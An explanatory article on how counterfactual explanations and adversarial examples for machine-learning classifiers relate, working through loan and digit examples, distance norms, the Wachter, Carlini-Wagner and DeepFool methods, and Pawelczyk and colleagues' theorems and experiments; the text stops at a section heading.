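# Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples: how they are related

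## What are counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples?

A counterfactual explanation describes or shows an input, similar to the original, for which a machine-learning model would have made a different decision. It is meant to explain a decision to a person, for example by telling a loan applicant that the bank's software would have approved the loan if their salary had been somewhat higher. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model gives a wrong output, such as a photograph that an image network mislabels as an ostrich after faint noise is added. Researchers find both in much the same way, by starting from a real input and searching for the closest one that gets a different output. But work on counterfactual explanations developed in a literature about law, fairness and making models intelligible, while work on adversarial examples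 developed in one about the reliability and security of software. Researchers in both fields disagree about whether the two are the same thing.

### One applicant, two ways to a loan

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2021) describes a woman who applies for a loan through a bank's online portal. She enters her age, salary, capital, number of open loans and number of pets, and the software rejects her application. When she asks why, the answer is that she would have received the loan if she earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer open loan. This answer is a counterfactual explanation, and she can plan around it or use it to dispute the decision.

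Suppose she would rather trick the system. The bank trained its software on past loans, which people with more pets tended to repay. Perhaps these people had higher salaries, since pets are expensive, or perhaps they also had children and were more reliable as a result. So she declares two more pets than she has. The bank will probably never check, since owners of fish or birds often have no official document to show. The bank approves the loan although nothing about her has changed, and Freiesleben counts the altered form as an adversarial example.

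A raise and two made-up budgerigars are both entered as numbers in a form, and either can change the same model's decision from refusal to approval.

### The vocabulary

The bank's software is a classifier, a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of classes, here "approved" or "rejected". Most classifiers first compute a number, the scoring function f(x), and the class changes where f crosses a threshold. Freiesleben also gives a version of the loan case with only two features, salary and pets. An applicant with one pet and €28,000 a year falls just short. Another €1,000 would carry him over, and so would two more pets. Writing s for salary in thousands of euros and p for the number of pets, a scoring function that fits these figures is

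f(s, p) = s + 0.5p − 29.5

with approval wherever f is zero or more. The applicant scores −1, and either change lifts him to 0. The inputs at which the output switches make up the decision boundary, in this case a straight line across a chart of salary against pets.

The perturbation, δ, is the difference between the changed input and the original. The raise is δ = (1, 0) and the change in pets is δ = (0, 2). Comparing their sizes requires a norm, which is a way of measuring size. Four norms are in common use. The table shows the size under each norm of both changes and of a mixture of the two that also reaches the boundary.

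| Norm | What it measures | €1,000 more | Two more pets | €800 more and 0.4 of a pet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed features | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the changes | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| L2 | straight-line length | 1 | 2 | 0.89 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |

The shortest route to approval depends on the norm, since the raise is shortest under L1 but the mixture is shorter under L2. It also depends on the units. If salary is measured in plain euros, the raise has length 1,000 while the pets still have length 2, so the nearest approved applicant becomes the one with the extra pets.

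Nobody owns 0.4 of a pet. Realistic inputs fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and this part is called the data manifold. Fractional and negative numbers of pets lie outside it, but the model still returns an answer for them because the formula accepts any numbers.

Images work the same way, but with more dimensions. A handwritten 6, scanned at 28 × 28 pixels, is a list of 784 brightness values, each between 0 and 1. A typical classifier computes a score for each of the ten digits and returns the digit with the highest score. The boundary between "6" and "5" is where those two scores tie for first place. Most points in this 784-dimensional space look like static on a screen, and the data manifold of legible digits is a tiny part of the space.

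Much of the later argument depends on the true label, which is the class an input really belongs to, whatever the model outputs. Human readers supply the true label of a digit. For a loan application, it is presumably whether the applicant would repay, which the bank learns only later, and usually never learns for the people it rejects. In Freiesleben's digit examples, the lower-left stroke is the main difference between a 6 and a 5, so a counterfactual that alters that stroke can turn a 6 into a real 5, changing the true label along with the output. But if someone scatters dots around a 0, the model may classify it as a 5 even though any person still sees a 0. Freiesleben imagines a postal service that pays the sender €5 for every misdirected letter, which would give someone a reason to draw the dots.

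### Where adversarial examples came from

Research on attacks against learned classifiers predates the current generation of neural networks. Freiesleben cites work from 2004 that covers classical models such as logistic regression. The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which tested the seemingly obvious assumption that a network that classifies an image correctly will also correctly classify everything very close to that image.

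For an image x and a different label l, they searched for the smallest perturbation, in the L2 norm, that makes the network output l while keeping every pixel in its permitted range. An exact solution is hard to compute for a neural network, so they approximated it. For every network and sample they tested, they found a misclassified image that a person could hardly tell from the original. For example, they perturbed a set of images that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the period, had classified correctly, and AlexNet then classified them as ostriches.

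In the digit experiments, one small network misread only 1.64% of its test set, but adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root-mean-square, on a scale from 0 to 1) made it misread every digit in its training set. Random noise is far less effective. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits barely readable to people, the classifier still got 51% of them right. Over 784 pixels, the adversarial change of 0.058 per pixel has an L2 length of about 1.6. That is more than turning one pixel from black to white, which has length 1, but the adversarial change escapes notice because it is spread thinly across the image.

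These examples were not flukes of one network's training. Perturbed digits made for a larger network also fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, while larger random noise fooled neither. Szegedy and colleagues also produced adversarial digits for plain linear classifiers, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy complained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that people often mistook the results for a flaw specific to deep networks.

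The 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues describes an adversarial example as an image that the network no longer classifies correctly, but its formula requires only that the output be l and does not include the true label. The description and the formula agree if a small perturbation cannot change what object a picture shows, a premise the paper states separately. Every nearby image with a new label is then a mistake. The premise is very safe for imperceptible changes to photographs, but much less so for loan applications, where €1,000 might really make the difference between repaying and defaulting. Recent definitions still include error. For example, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a small, well-crafted change intended to make the model give the wrong output. Others do not include error, and much of the dispute over whether counterfactual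 explanations and adversarial examples are the same is about whether it belongs in the definition.

### Where counterfactual explanations came from

Counterfactual explanations started from a legal and social problem. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) were concerned with people subject to automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. They argued that the regulation contained no legally binding right to an explanation, though Freiesleben reads it as guaranteeing one for fully automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues thought that even with such a right, explaining a model's inner workings would be of little use to a layperson, since those workings can involve millions of interacting variables. Companies also have reasons to keep them private: to protect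 trade secrets, to protect other people's privacy, and to prevent applicants from gaming the system.

Wachter and colleagues proposed explaining a decision by reporting how it depends on facts about the person, without describing the system's inner workings. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 a year is told that the bank would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. In general, the explanation lists the variables and values that led to the score, then gives other values that would have led to a different one, ideally with as little change as possible. Wachter and colleagues wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what would have to change for a better result in future.

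Related kinds of explanation already existed. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares counterfactual explanations with the "principal reasons" that United States credit laws have long required lenders to give. Both present a few features as the relevant ones and omit the rest. Wachter and colleagues cite Martens and Provost, who explained why a program had classified a website as "adult" by finding words whose removal would change the classification.

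They added a connection to philosophy, where a counterfactual is a conditional about how things would have been. *Counterfactuals* (Arregui, 2025) begins with the example that opens David Lewis's 1973 book on the subject, that kangaroos without tails would topple over. On Lewis's account, this is true if kangaroos topple over in the possible situations, or "worlds", where they have no tails and everything else is as similar to our world as that change allows. Similarly, the smallest change that gets the applicant the loan describes the closest possible world in which the applicant gets it.

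Lewis's account leaves open what "closest" means. He later offered some guidance (close worlds keep the laws of nature and match the actual facts for as long as possible) but, as Freiesleben reports, admitted that similarity remained the weak point of his theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) treats similarity accounts as one contested approach among several. In machine learning, a distance function defines closeness, which makes it computable but also somewhat arbitrary, as the pet and euro examples showed. Wachter and colleagues suggested starting with the L1 norm, with each feature's change divided by a measure of how much that feature varies across the data, and refining the choice for the task.

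The method also borrows from Lewis more loosely than the phrase "closest possible world" suggests. A world in which someone earns £15,000 more is probably one in which she has a different job, longer hours or a new address. The loan statement leaves out these differences and gives only the new output when an entry in the input is changed. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not use knowledge of the world's causal structure. They say that in practice it resembles Lewis's work less than it does the "mini-surgeries" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sets one variable by hand in a model of causes.

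### "A counterfactual by a different name"

Wachter and colleagues noticed from the beginning that counterfactual explanations overlap with adversarial examples. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) quotes them as acknowledging that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name", and Freiesleben cites the phrase in the same way. The original remark, which begins "Essentially, this is", is narrower. It comes right after a description of DeepFool, a 2016 method for attacking image classifiers, which defines its perturbation as the smallest change to an image that changes the classification. Wachter and colleagues add that the two searches coincide "under the right choice of distance function".

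The remark therefore concerns a definition that does not require the model to make an error, and it comes with a condition about distance. The description of adversarial methods elsewhere in the passage also changed, from looking for a nearby point that the model misclassifies in an early version of the article to looking for one that it classifies differently from the original in the later version. Wachter and colleagues also did not think the two fields were interchangeable in practice. They objected to the distances that attackers use and doubted that the resulting images come from a "possible world".

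"They are the same" can mean at least four things, and people who say it do not always specify which.

The claim that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are the same may be a claim about the objective. Both can be posed as the same problem, which is to minimise the distance from the original input subject to a different output. Browne and Swift mean this when they call the two formally equivalent, and one can check it by comparing the two formulations.

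The claim that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are related may mean that the same algorithms can find both. Wachter and colleagues say that many optimisation techniques from the adversarial literature apply directly to counterfactual explanations. But a shared objective doesn't require shared methods, and not every shortcut suits both problems. An attacker can stop at any close input that fools the model, whereas Freiesleben thinks an explanation needs the closest one and warns that methods built for attacks may not find it.

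Counterfactual and adversarial methods can also be compared by whether they produce the same point when run on the same model and input. Only experiments can show how close the points are, because a shared objective does not guarantee the same result. The objective leaves the choice of distance function open, and on a neural network the search can settle on one of many local optima. Wachter and colleagues restarted their search from several random positions for this second reason.

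The last possibility is that the two are the same concept. Freiesleben denies this because a classifier that never erred would still have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. He reports that others treat adversarial examples as a special kind of counterfactual explanation, one that aims to deceive. Comparing data points cannot settle the question, because an applicant who invents two pets and an otherwise identical applicant who really owns two pets would send the bank the same form.

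## Do the two solve the same mathematical problem?

The claim that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples share an objective is the easiest to check, because both literatures write their objectives down. Browne and Swift put the two in one formula. Given an input x that the classifier h assigns to class y, find the perturbation δ that solves

minimise d(x, x + δ) subject to h(x + δ) = y′

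where d is a distance, usually a norm of δ, and y′ is some class other than y. For the loan applicant y′ is "approved". For the person who scatters dots around a 0, it is "5".

Definitions in the attack literature vary slightly from this formula. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, measure δ in the L2 norm and accept any output other than the current one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, name a target class and require every pixel to stay between 0 and 1. Their target must also differ from the correct label of x, whereas a counterfactual must differ from the model's current output. The two requirements differ only when the model already misclassifies x. In that case, an attacker who accepts any wrong class doesn't need to change x, but a counterfactual still requires a change.

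The constraint h(x + δ) = y′ is awkward to search with. A classifier's output stays at "rejected" until the moment it flips, so it gives no hint about which direction to move in. The scoring function f changes gradually and does give a hint, so most methods replace the constraint with a penalty on the score:

minimise d(x, x + δ) + weight × penalty(f(x + δ))

Wachter's method and the Carlini-Wagner attack both have this form, with different penalties. DeepFool has no penalty and instead uses the geometry of the decision boundary.

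### Three routes to one point

A linear model with two features is enough to compare them. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10

with approval wherever f is zero or more, and let the applicant be x = (1, 1), who scores −3. In the general notation f(x) = w·x + b, the weights are w = (3, 4) and b = −10. The decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10. The vector w is perpendicular to this line and points in the direction in which the score rises fastest.

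The nearest approved point in straight-line distance is the foot of the perpendicular from x to the boundary. Moving x by tw raises the score by t‖w‖², where ‖w‖² = 3² + 4² = 25. The applicant needs 3 more points, so t = 3/25 = 0.12 and δ = tw = (0.36, 0.48), which has length 0.6. The new point is (1.36, 1.48), and its score is 3 × 1.36 + 4 × 1.48 = 10.

DeepFool computes this directly. Its step is

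δ = −f(x)w / ‖w‖²

which is the formula for projecting a point onto a line, or onto a flat boundary in any number of dimensions. Since the result lies on the boundary and the aim is to cross it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. In the example this gives (0.367, 0.490) and a score of 0.06.

Wachter and colleagues penalise the squared gap between the new score and a target. They put the weight on this penalty, solve for x′, increase the weight and solve again, until the score is close enough to the target. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, move the weight to the other term and use the squared L2 norm as the distance:

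minimise (f(x + δ) − s)² + λ‖δ‖²

Here s is the target score, and λ is the reciprocal of Wachter's weight, so it has to shrink where Wachter's grows. (Pawelczyk and colleagues kept the instruction to increase it, which in their form would pull the counterfactual back towards x.)

For a linear score, write m = s − f(x) for the number of points the applicant is short of the target. The objective becomes (w·δ − m)² + λ‖δ‖². At its minimum the gradient is zero:

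(w·δ − m)w + λδ = 0

So δ must be a multiple of w. Putting δ = tw into the equation gives t‖w‖² − m + λt = 0, and hence

δ = m w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

With s = 0, the example has m = 3 and δ = 3w/(λ + 25). For any λ above zero, this change falls short of the boundary, and it approaches (0.36, 0.48) as λ goes to zero. Setting λ to zero doesn't work because the distance then drops out of the objective, and every point on the boundary is an equally good solution.

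Carlini and Wagner tried seven penalties and preferred one that compares the model's score for the target class with its highest score for any other class. The penalty is the target's shortfall, or zero if the target is already ahead. This shape, a straight slope that ends at a flat floor, is called a hinge. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that in a two-class model, where the classes score f and −f, it reduces to max(0, −2f). The attack then solves

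minimise ‖δ‖² + c · max(0, −2f(x + δ))

On the rejected side of the boundary, the gradient is 2δ − 2cw, which is zero at δ = cw. In the example, the score at that point is −3 + 25c, so any c below 0.12 leaves the applicant rejected, and c = 0.12 takes her exactly to the boundary. With a larger c, the penalty pushes her towards the boundary from the rejected side, but once she is across, the penalty is zero and the distance term pulls her back, so the minimum stays at the foot of the perpendicular.

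| Method | Setting | δ | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | λ = 25 | (0.18, 0.24) | −1.5 |
| Wachter | λ = 1 | (0.346, 0.462) | −0.115 |
| Wachter | λ = 0.01 | (0.3599, 0.4798) | −0.0012 |
| Carlini-Wagner | c = 0.06 | (0.18, 0.24) | −1.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner | c = 0.12 | (0.36, 0.48) | 0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | c = 1 | (0.36, 0.48) | 0 |
| DeepFool | before the 2% overshoot | (0.36, 0.48) | 0 |

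The squared penalty flattens as the score nears its target, so no finite weight gets the score all the way there. The hinge penalty keeps a constant slope up to the boundary, so a large enough finite weight brings the score to it. On a linear model, this is the only difference between the two penalties, and it disappears as the weight goes to infinity.

The methods also have matching controls for how far past the boundary to go. Raising the target score s gives a counterfactual that the model approves with more confidence. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a parameter κ that does the same by letting the penalty fall below zero, down to −κ. In the two-class linear case, setting κ = 2s gives the same point as a target score of s. For example, both methods return (0.6, 0.8) when s = 2 and κ = 4. DeepFool's only such control is its overshoot.

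### What the norm changes

All three solutions used the L2 norm. The same model and the same applicant give quite different answers under other norms.

| Norm minimised | δ | L1 size | L2 size | L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| L2 | (0.36, 0.48) | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| L∞ | (0.43, 0.43) | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

L1 adds the changes in x₁ and x₂. A unit of change in x₂ shifts the score by 4 points and a unit in x₁ by only 3, so the smallest change that closes the 3-point gap is in x₂ alone, and its size is 3/4 = 0.75. L∞ counts only the larger of the two changes, so once x₂ has moved by some amount, moving x₁ by the same amount adds nothing to the distance. Moving both together shifts the score by 7 points per unit, so the distance is 3/7, or about 0.43. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a DeepFool step for other norms, and their L∞ version, |f(x)|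 divided by the sum of the absolute weights, produces the same 3/7.

The L1 answer reads like an explanation because it changes one feature by a specific amount. The L∞ answer changes every feature slightly, as an inconspicuous attack on an image would. Both use the same model, input and objective apart from the norm, so the norm alone makes the first change sparse and the second spread out.

Wachter and colleagues objected to the distances used in most attacks because they lead to small changes in many features. They preferred L1, which tends to change few. But attackers can want sparse changes too, and Carlini and Wagner built a version of their attack for L0, which counts the changed pixels. Gradient descent can't minimise this count, so the attack repeatedly runs the L2 version, finds pixels that have little effect on the output and freezes them at their original values. In the L2 solution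 to the two-feature example, x₁ contributes 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 points and x₂ contributes 1.92. If the attack freezes x₁, which contributes less, the next round returns (0, 0.75), the same sparse answer as under L1.

Browne and Swift conclude that the choice of metric does not fundamentally change the nature of the method. This is right about the form of the problem, but the metric can greatly change the solution and the advice someone would draw from it. So can the scaling that Wachter and colleagues apply to each feature. Suppose the median absolute deviation, their measure of how much a feature varies, is 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. A unit of x₁ then adds half as much to the distance as a unit of x₂, and the L1 solution switches from (0, 0.75) to (1, 0), so an applicant would be told about x₁ instead of x₂.

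Pawelczyk and colleagues drop these weights to make the comparison fair, and remark that the mathematics can accommodate them. This is true if both methods use the same weights. But when only Wachter's search uses them, with the deviations above and a weighted L2 distance, it returns about (0.69, 0.23), while DeepFool on the raw features still returns (0.36, 0.48).

### Pawelczyk and colleagues' theorems

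Pawelczyk and colleagues turned this comparison into two theorems about linear scores. Write x_W for the counterfactual that Wachter's method finds, and x_CW and x_DF for the adversarial examples from Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. Theorem 1 is

‖x_W − x_CW‖ₚ ≤ ‖ (1/λ)(I − wwᵀ/(λ + ‖w‖²))(s − f(x)) − cI ‖ₚ · ‖w‖ₚ

Here I is the identity matrix, wwᵀ is the matrix of products of pairs of weights, and the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Theorem 2 has the same form for x_DF, but adds f(x)I/‖w‖² where Theorem 1 subtracts cI.

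Both bounds are smaller when the original score is close to the target, because the input then starts near the boundary. If the applicant had scored −0.3 instead of −3, with c reduced to match, every distance in the example would be a tenth as large. When λ is small, smaller weights also shrink the bounds, even though they move the boundary further away.

But the bounds are much looser than the actual distances. The matrix multiplies w, so only its effect in the direction of w matters, but the bound uses the matrix's norm, which also covers every other direction, where the factor 1/λ grows without limit as λ approaches 0. In the example with s = 0, λ = 1 and c = 0.12, the two points are 0.023 apart, and Theorem 1 guarantees only that they are within 14.4. With λ = 0.01, they are 0.00024 apart and the bound is about 1,500. So the bound is least informative when the two methods agree most closely.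 Pawelczyk and colleagues found no violations of their bounds in experiments, but that is weak support when a bound can be several hundred times the true distance.

The evidence for equivalence is in the appendix, which gives exact distances. For Carlini-Wagner it is

|(s − f(x))/(λ + ‖w‖²) − c| · ‖w‖ₚ

and this goes to zero if λ goes to zero and c = (s − f(x))/‖w‖². The formula relies on δ = cw as the attack's solution for every c, which ignores the kink in the hinge. With c = 1 it would send the applicant to δ = (3, 4) and a score of 22, although (0.36, 0.48) also gets her approved and costs far less. The mistake does no harm to the result. The value of c that Pawelczyk and colleagues choose is the largest for which their formula is right when s = 0, and the true agreement extends to every larger c. For DeepFool, the L2 distance as λ goes to zero is |s|/‖w‖, so the two coincide when the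 target is the boundary itself. In the earlier case with s = 2 they are 2/5 = 0.4 apart.

A more visible error affected the preprint. There, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) had the right solution in matrix form but dropped a factor of 1/λ when they simplified it, in equation 15 of the appendix. The result was δ = mλw/(λ + ‖w‖²) instead of δ = mw/(λ + ‖w‖²). They then asked which λ makes the new score hit the target, and got

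λ* = ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1)

This λ* is negative whenever ‖w‖² is below 1, which should have raised suspicion, because a negative λ would reward the search for moving further away. The preprint notes that λ* can be negative but uses it anyway. Under the correct formula, no positive λ gives a solution that reaches the target exactly.

The size of the error depends on the model. In the example, λ* is 25/24, and the correct formula with that value gives (0.346, 0.461) and a score of −0.12, which is nearly enough. The error is larger in the pet-and-salary model, where w = (1, 0.5), ‖w‖² = 1.25 and λ* = 5. The applicant who was one point short would get advice to earn €160 more and acquire 0.08 of a pet, and would still score −0.8. As λ goes to zero, the advice approaches €800 more and 0.4 of a pet, which would take the applicant to the nearest point on the boundary.

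The published version includes the missing factor and replaces λ* with the limit as λ goes to zero. Near the end of the proof of Theorem 2, it still has −f(x) where subtracting DeepFool's step should give +f(x), but the next line is correct. The theorems never depended on the omission, since both versions include 1/λ in the bounds. So the main finding still holds. On a linear model, with the same norm and the boundary as target, Wachter's search converges to the point that both attacks return.

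### Searching among realistic inputs

Pawelczyk and colleagues also compare two methods that use a generative model instead of searching the input space directly. The model learns from real data to produce similar inputs. An encoder I turns an input into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and a decoder G turns a code back into an input. Searching over codes keeps the results close to the data manifold if the decoder has learned it well.

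The counterfactual method, C-CHVAE, comes from earlier work by Pawelczyk with other colleagues. It divides the features into those that may change and those that must stay fixed, and looks for the smallest change in the code that alters the decision:

minimise ‖Δz‖ subject to h(G(I(x_free) + Δz), x_fixed) ≠ h(x)

The attack, by Zhao, Dua and Singh, produces what they call natural adversarial examples. It looks for the code z̃ nearest to that of the original input whose decoded version gets a different output:

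minimise ‖z̃ − I(x)‖ subject to h(G(z̃)) ≠ h(x)

If no feature is fixed, x_free is all of x, and writing z̃ as I(x) + Δz turns the attack's objective into the counterfactual one. This is the whole proof of Pawelczyk and colleagues' Proposition 1. The proof assumes that the methods share an encoder and a decoder, but the original versions use different ones. C-CHVAE uses a variational autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder are trained together. The attack uses a generative adversarial network, with a separately trained network to find the codes.

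To apply such a search to the two-feature model, suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in real data, so a code is a single number z that decodes to (z, z). The applicant's code is 1. A decoded input scores 7z − 10, so the decision changes at z = 10/7, and both methods return about (1.43, 1.43). The nearest point on the decision boundary, (1.36, 1.48), is slightly closer to the applicant in straight-line distance, but its unequal features would be unlike anyone's in the data. Now suppose that C-CHVAE must keep x₂ at 1, so its code controls only x₁. It then has to raise x₁ to 2, while the attack, which has no fixed features, still returns (1.43, 1.43).

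In practice, both methods search by sampling. C-CHVAE samples codes within some radius of the original code and enlarges the radius until the decision changes. The attack does the same with successive rings around the code. Because the sampling is random, even two runs of the same method can return different points. Pawelczyk and colleagues' Lemma 2 limits the distance between the two methods' results. If the decoder magnifies distances by at most L, and the searches succeed at radii r_C and r_N, the results lie within L(r_C + r_N) of each other.

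This follows from both codes being near the same starting code, and it would also hold for two changes in opposite directions. The estimate of L can also be very large. A standard formula that Pawelczyk and colleagues cite multiplies a layer's width by its largest weight, then raises the product to the power of the number of layers. For a three-layer decoder with 32 units per layer and weights of up to 1, it gives 32³ = 32,768. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the lemma with linear encoders and decoders.

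### Curved boundaries and fixed or categorical features

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so no formula gives the nearest point on it. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current input, projects the input onto the resulting linear boundary, and repeats from the new point until the output changes. With more than two classes, it calculates the distance to each competing class and steps towards the nearest. A counterfactual or a targeted attack has to reach one particular class, so it may need to move the input further.

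The methods can give different answers when the decision boundary is curved. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ − 2 and the same applicant at (1, 1), who scores −1. The gradient there is (1, 1), so DeepFool moves by (0.5, 0.5), reaches a score of 0.25, and stops. The nearest point on the curve x₁x₂ = 2 is (0.41, 0.41) away. DeepFool's perturbation is about a fifth too long, while either penalty method would find the shorter one if it reached its optimum. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

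Penalty methods aren't guaranteed to find the smallest change either, because they can get stuck in local optima. On one small digit network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared two methods designed to minimize the change. DeepFool's perturbations averaged 20% of the image's L2 norm, while those from the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues averaged 25%.

The choice of penalty also starts to matter on a network. Carlini and Wagner's worst penalty produced perturbations three times as large as their best. The worst was cross-entropy, a standard training loss that earlier attacks mostly used. They also found that a large c makes the first steps of the search too greedy, because those steps lower the penalty as fast as possible without keeping the distance small. So they look for the smallest c that works, although on a linear model any larger one would work equally well.

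Like Wachter and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner search with the Adam optimiser and random restarts. An attacker keeps only the closest result, but Wachter and colleagues suggest that the other results can serve as a varied set of explanations, since an applicant may find one much easier to act on than another.

Pawelczyk and colleagues' theorems cover a network only through its linear approximation around x. Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's score rose almost linearly along the straight path from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9 on two image datasets. This is some evidence that the approximation is reasonable for images over short distances. It may be less accurate for a loan applicant who needs a large change, because the score's slope may change several times along the way.

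Fixed features are easy to handle. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that one can take the gradient over only the changeable features, which amounts to deleting the other weights from w. If x₁ is the applicant's age, all three methods run on x₂ alone return (0, 0.75). If only the counterfactual search keeps age fixed, its answer is 0.45 away from DeepFool's (0.36, 0.48). Limits on a feature's range can also make the answers differ. If x₂ cannot exceed 1.2, the Carlini-Wagner attack, which enforces such limits, returns (0.73, 0.2), while the basic Wachter and DeepFool formulas still return a point outside the range. Pawelczyk and colleagues' proof omits the attack's range limits.

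Whole numbers and categories cause more trouble. Carlini and Wagner need each pixel to take one of 256 values, so they solve the problem as if any value were allowed and then round. If rounding spoils the result, they adjust one pixel at a time until it works. This never failed, because the pixel values are so closely spaced. Whole numbers of pets are further apart, so rounding matters more. For the applicant who is one point short, the nearest solution was €800 and 0.4 of a pet, and rounding the pets down leaves him with a score of −0.2. Finding the nearest valid answer, €1,000 and no pets, requires a new search over whole numbers of pets.

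A categorical feature has no values between its options. Models usually represent it with a column for each option, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Suppose an applicant rents, and the model subtracts 1 point for renting and adds 2 for owning, so the score is −1, with the threshold again at zero. All three methods move to 0.8 in the "rents" column and 0.4 in the "owns" column, a combination no real applicant can have. The only real alternative is owning, which is a change more than three times as long and raises the score to 2, well above the threshold. A method that permits only real options has to compare them one by one, and the projection formula no longer gives the answer for either a counterfactual or an attack.

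## How similar are the results when both are run on the same model?

According to the algebra, Wachter's search, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool should agree on a linear model once their settings match. In practice, the data have many features, the model may be nonlinear, and an optimiser may stop before it reaches the exact minimum. In 2022, Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the agreement on real data, in what appears to be the first systematic comparison of counterfactual and adversarial methods.

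The experiments used three datasets. Adult describes 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers 10,000 criminal defendants, and the task is to predict whether to release them on bail. German Credit contains 1,000 credit applications. Two models were trained on each dataset, a logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, and a neural network with hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 units. The network was only one percentage point more accurate than the logistic regression on each dataset (85% against 84% on COMPAS, for example), so it may have learned something close to a linear rule.

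The experiment included two counterfactual methods, Wachter's and C-CHVAE, and three attacks: Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and the natural adversarial examples of Zhao, Dua and Singh. Each method had to turn an unfavourable output into a favourable one for people in the 20% of the data held out from training. Every method used the L2 norm on features scaled between 0 and 1, and could change any feature, including age and gender.

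### Two measures of agreement

The first measure is the share of people for whom a counterfactual x_CE and an adversarial example x_AE nearly coincide:

‖x_CE − x_AE‖₂ / √d < θ

Here d is the number of features, so the left side is the root-mean-square difference per feature. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried thresholds θ of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1.

The second is the Spearman rank correlation between the two perturbations. It ranks the features by how much each method changed them and compares the rankings. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. For n features without ties, the formula is

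ρ = 1 − 6 Σr² / (n(n² − 1))

where r is the difference between a feature's two ranks.

The measures can disagree. Suppose a counterfactual changes four features by (0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0) and an attack changes them by (0.03, 0.01, 0.02, 0). The rankings differ only in the order of the second and third features, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. But the root-mean-square difference is 0.14, which exceeds even the loosest threshold. Now suppose there are 25 features, the counterfactual changes only the first by 0.3, and the attack changes only the second by 0.3. Their rank correlation is about −0.04, but the root-mean-square difference is 0.085, so they count as a match at θ = 0.1 despite having no changed feature in common. Any two sufficiently small perturbations will match, whichever features they change, so people close to the decision boundary raise the share of matches.

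### What the experiments found

Pawelczyk and colleagues report the shares of matches only in bar charts. Wachter's counterfactuals often matched the outputs of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, even at strict thresholds. C-CHVAE matched the natural attack more often than it matched the other two. The rank correlations, averaged over people, follow the same pattern. The table's last column covers every pairing of a method that searches the input space directly with one that searches an autoencoder's latent codes.

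| Data and model | Wachter and Carlini-Wagner | Wachter and DeepFool | C-CHVAE and natural attack | Direct and latent-space search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.57–0.68 |
| COMPAS, network | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Adult, network | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.63–0.74 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.44–0.57 |
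| German Credit, network | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.71–0.72 |

Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that the counterfactuals and adversarial examples are "close to being equivalent", but this holds only for methods that search the same space. When the methods search different spaces, the agreement is much weaker and varies a lot from person to person. For Wachter's method and the natural attack on the COMPAS logistic regression, the mean agreement is 0.57 and the standard deviation is 0.35.

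The table doesn't compare the two counterfactual methods with each other, but one can work out their approximate correlation on the COMPAS network. The feature rankings from C-CHVAE and the natural attack have a correlation of 1.00 there. Wachter's method has a correlation of 0.71 with the natural attack, so its correlation with C-CHVAE must also be about 0.71. Its correlation with DeepFool is 0.97, so on this model it agrees far more with an attack than with the other counterfactual method. Whether a method searches inputs or latent codes predicts its output much better than whether it was designed to explain or to deceive.

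### A shortfall on the linear models

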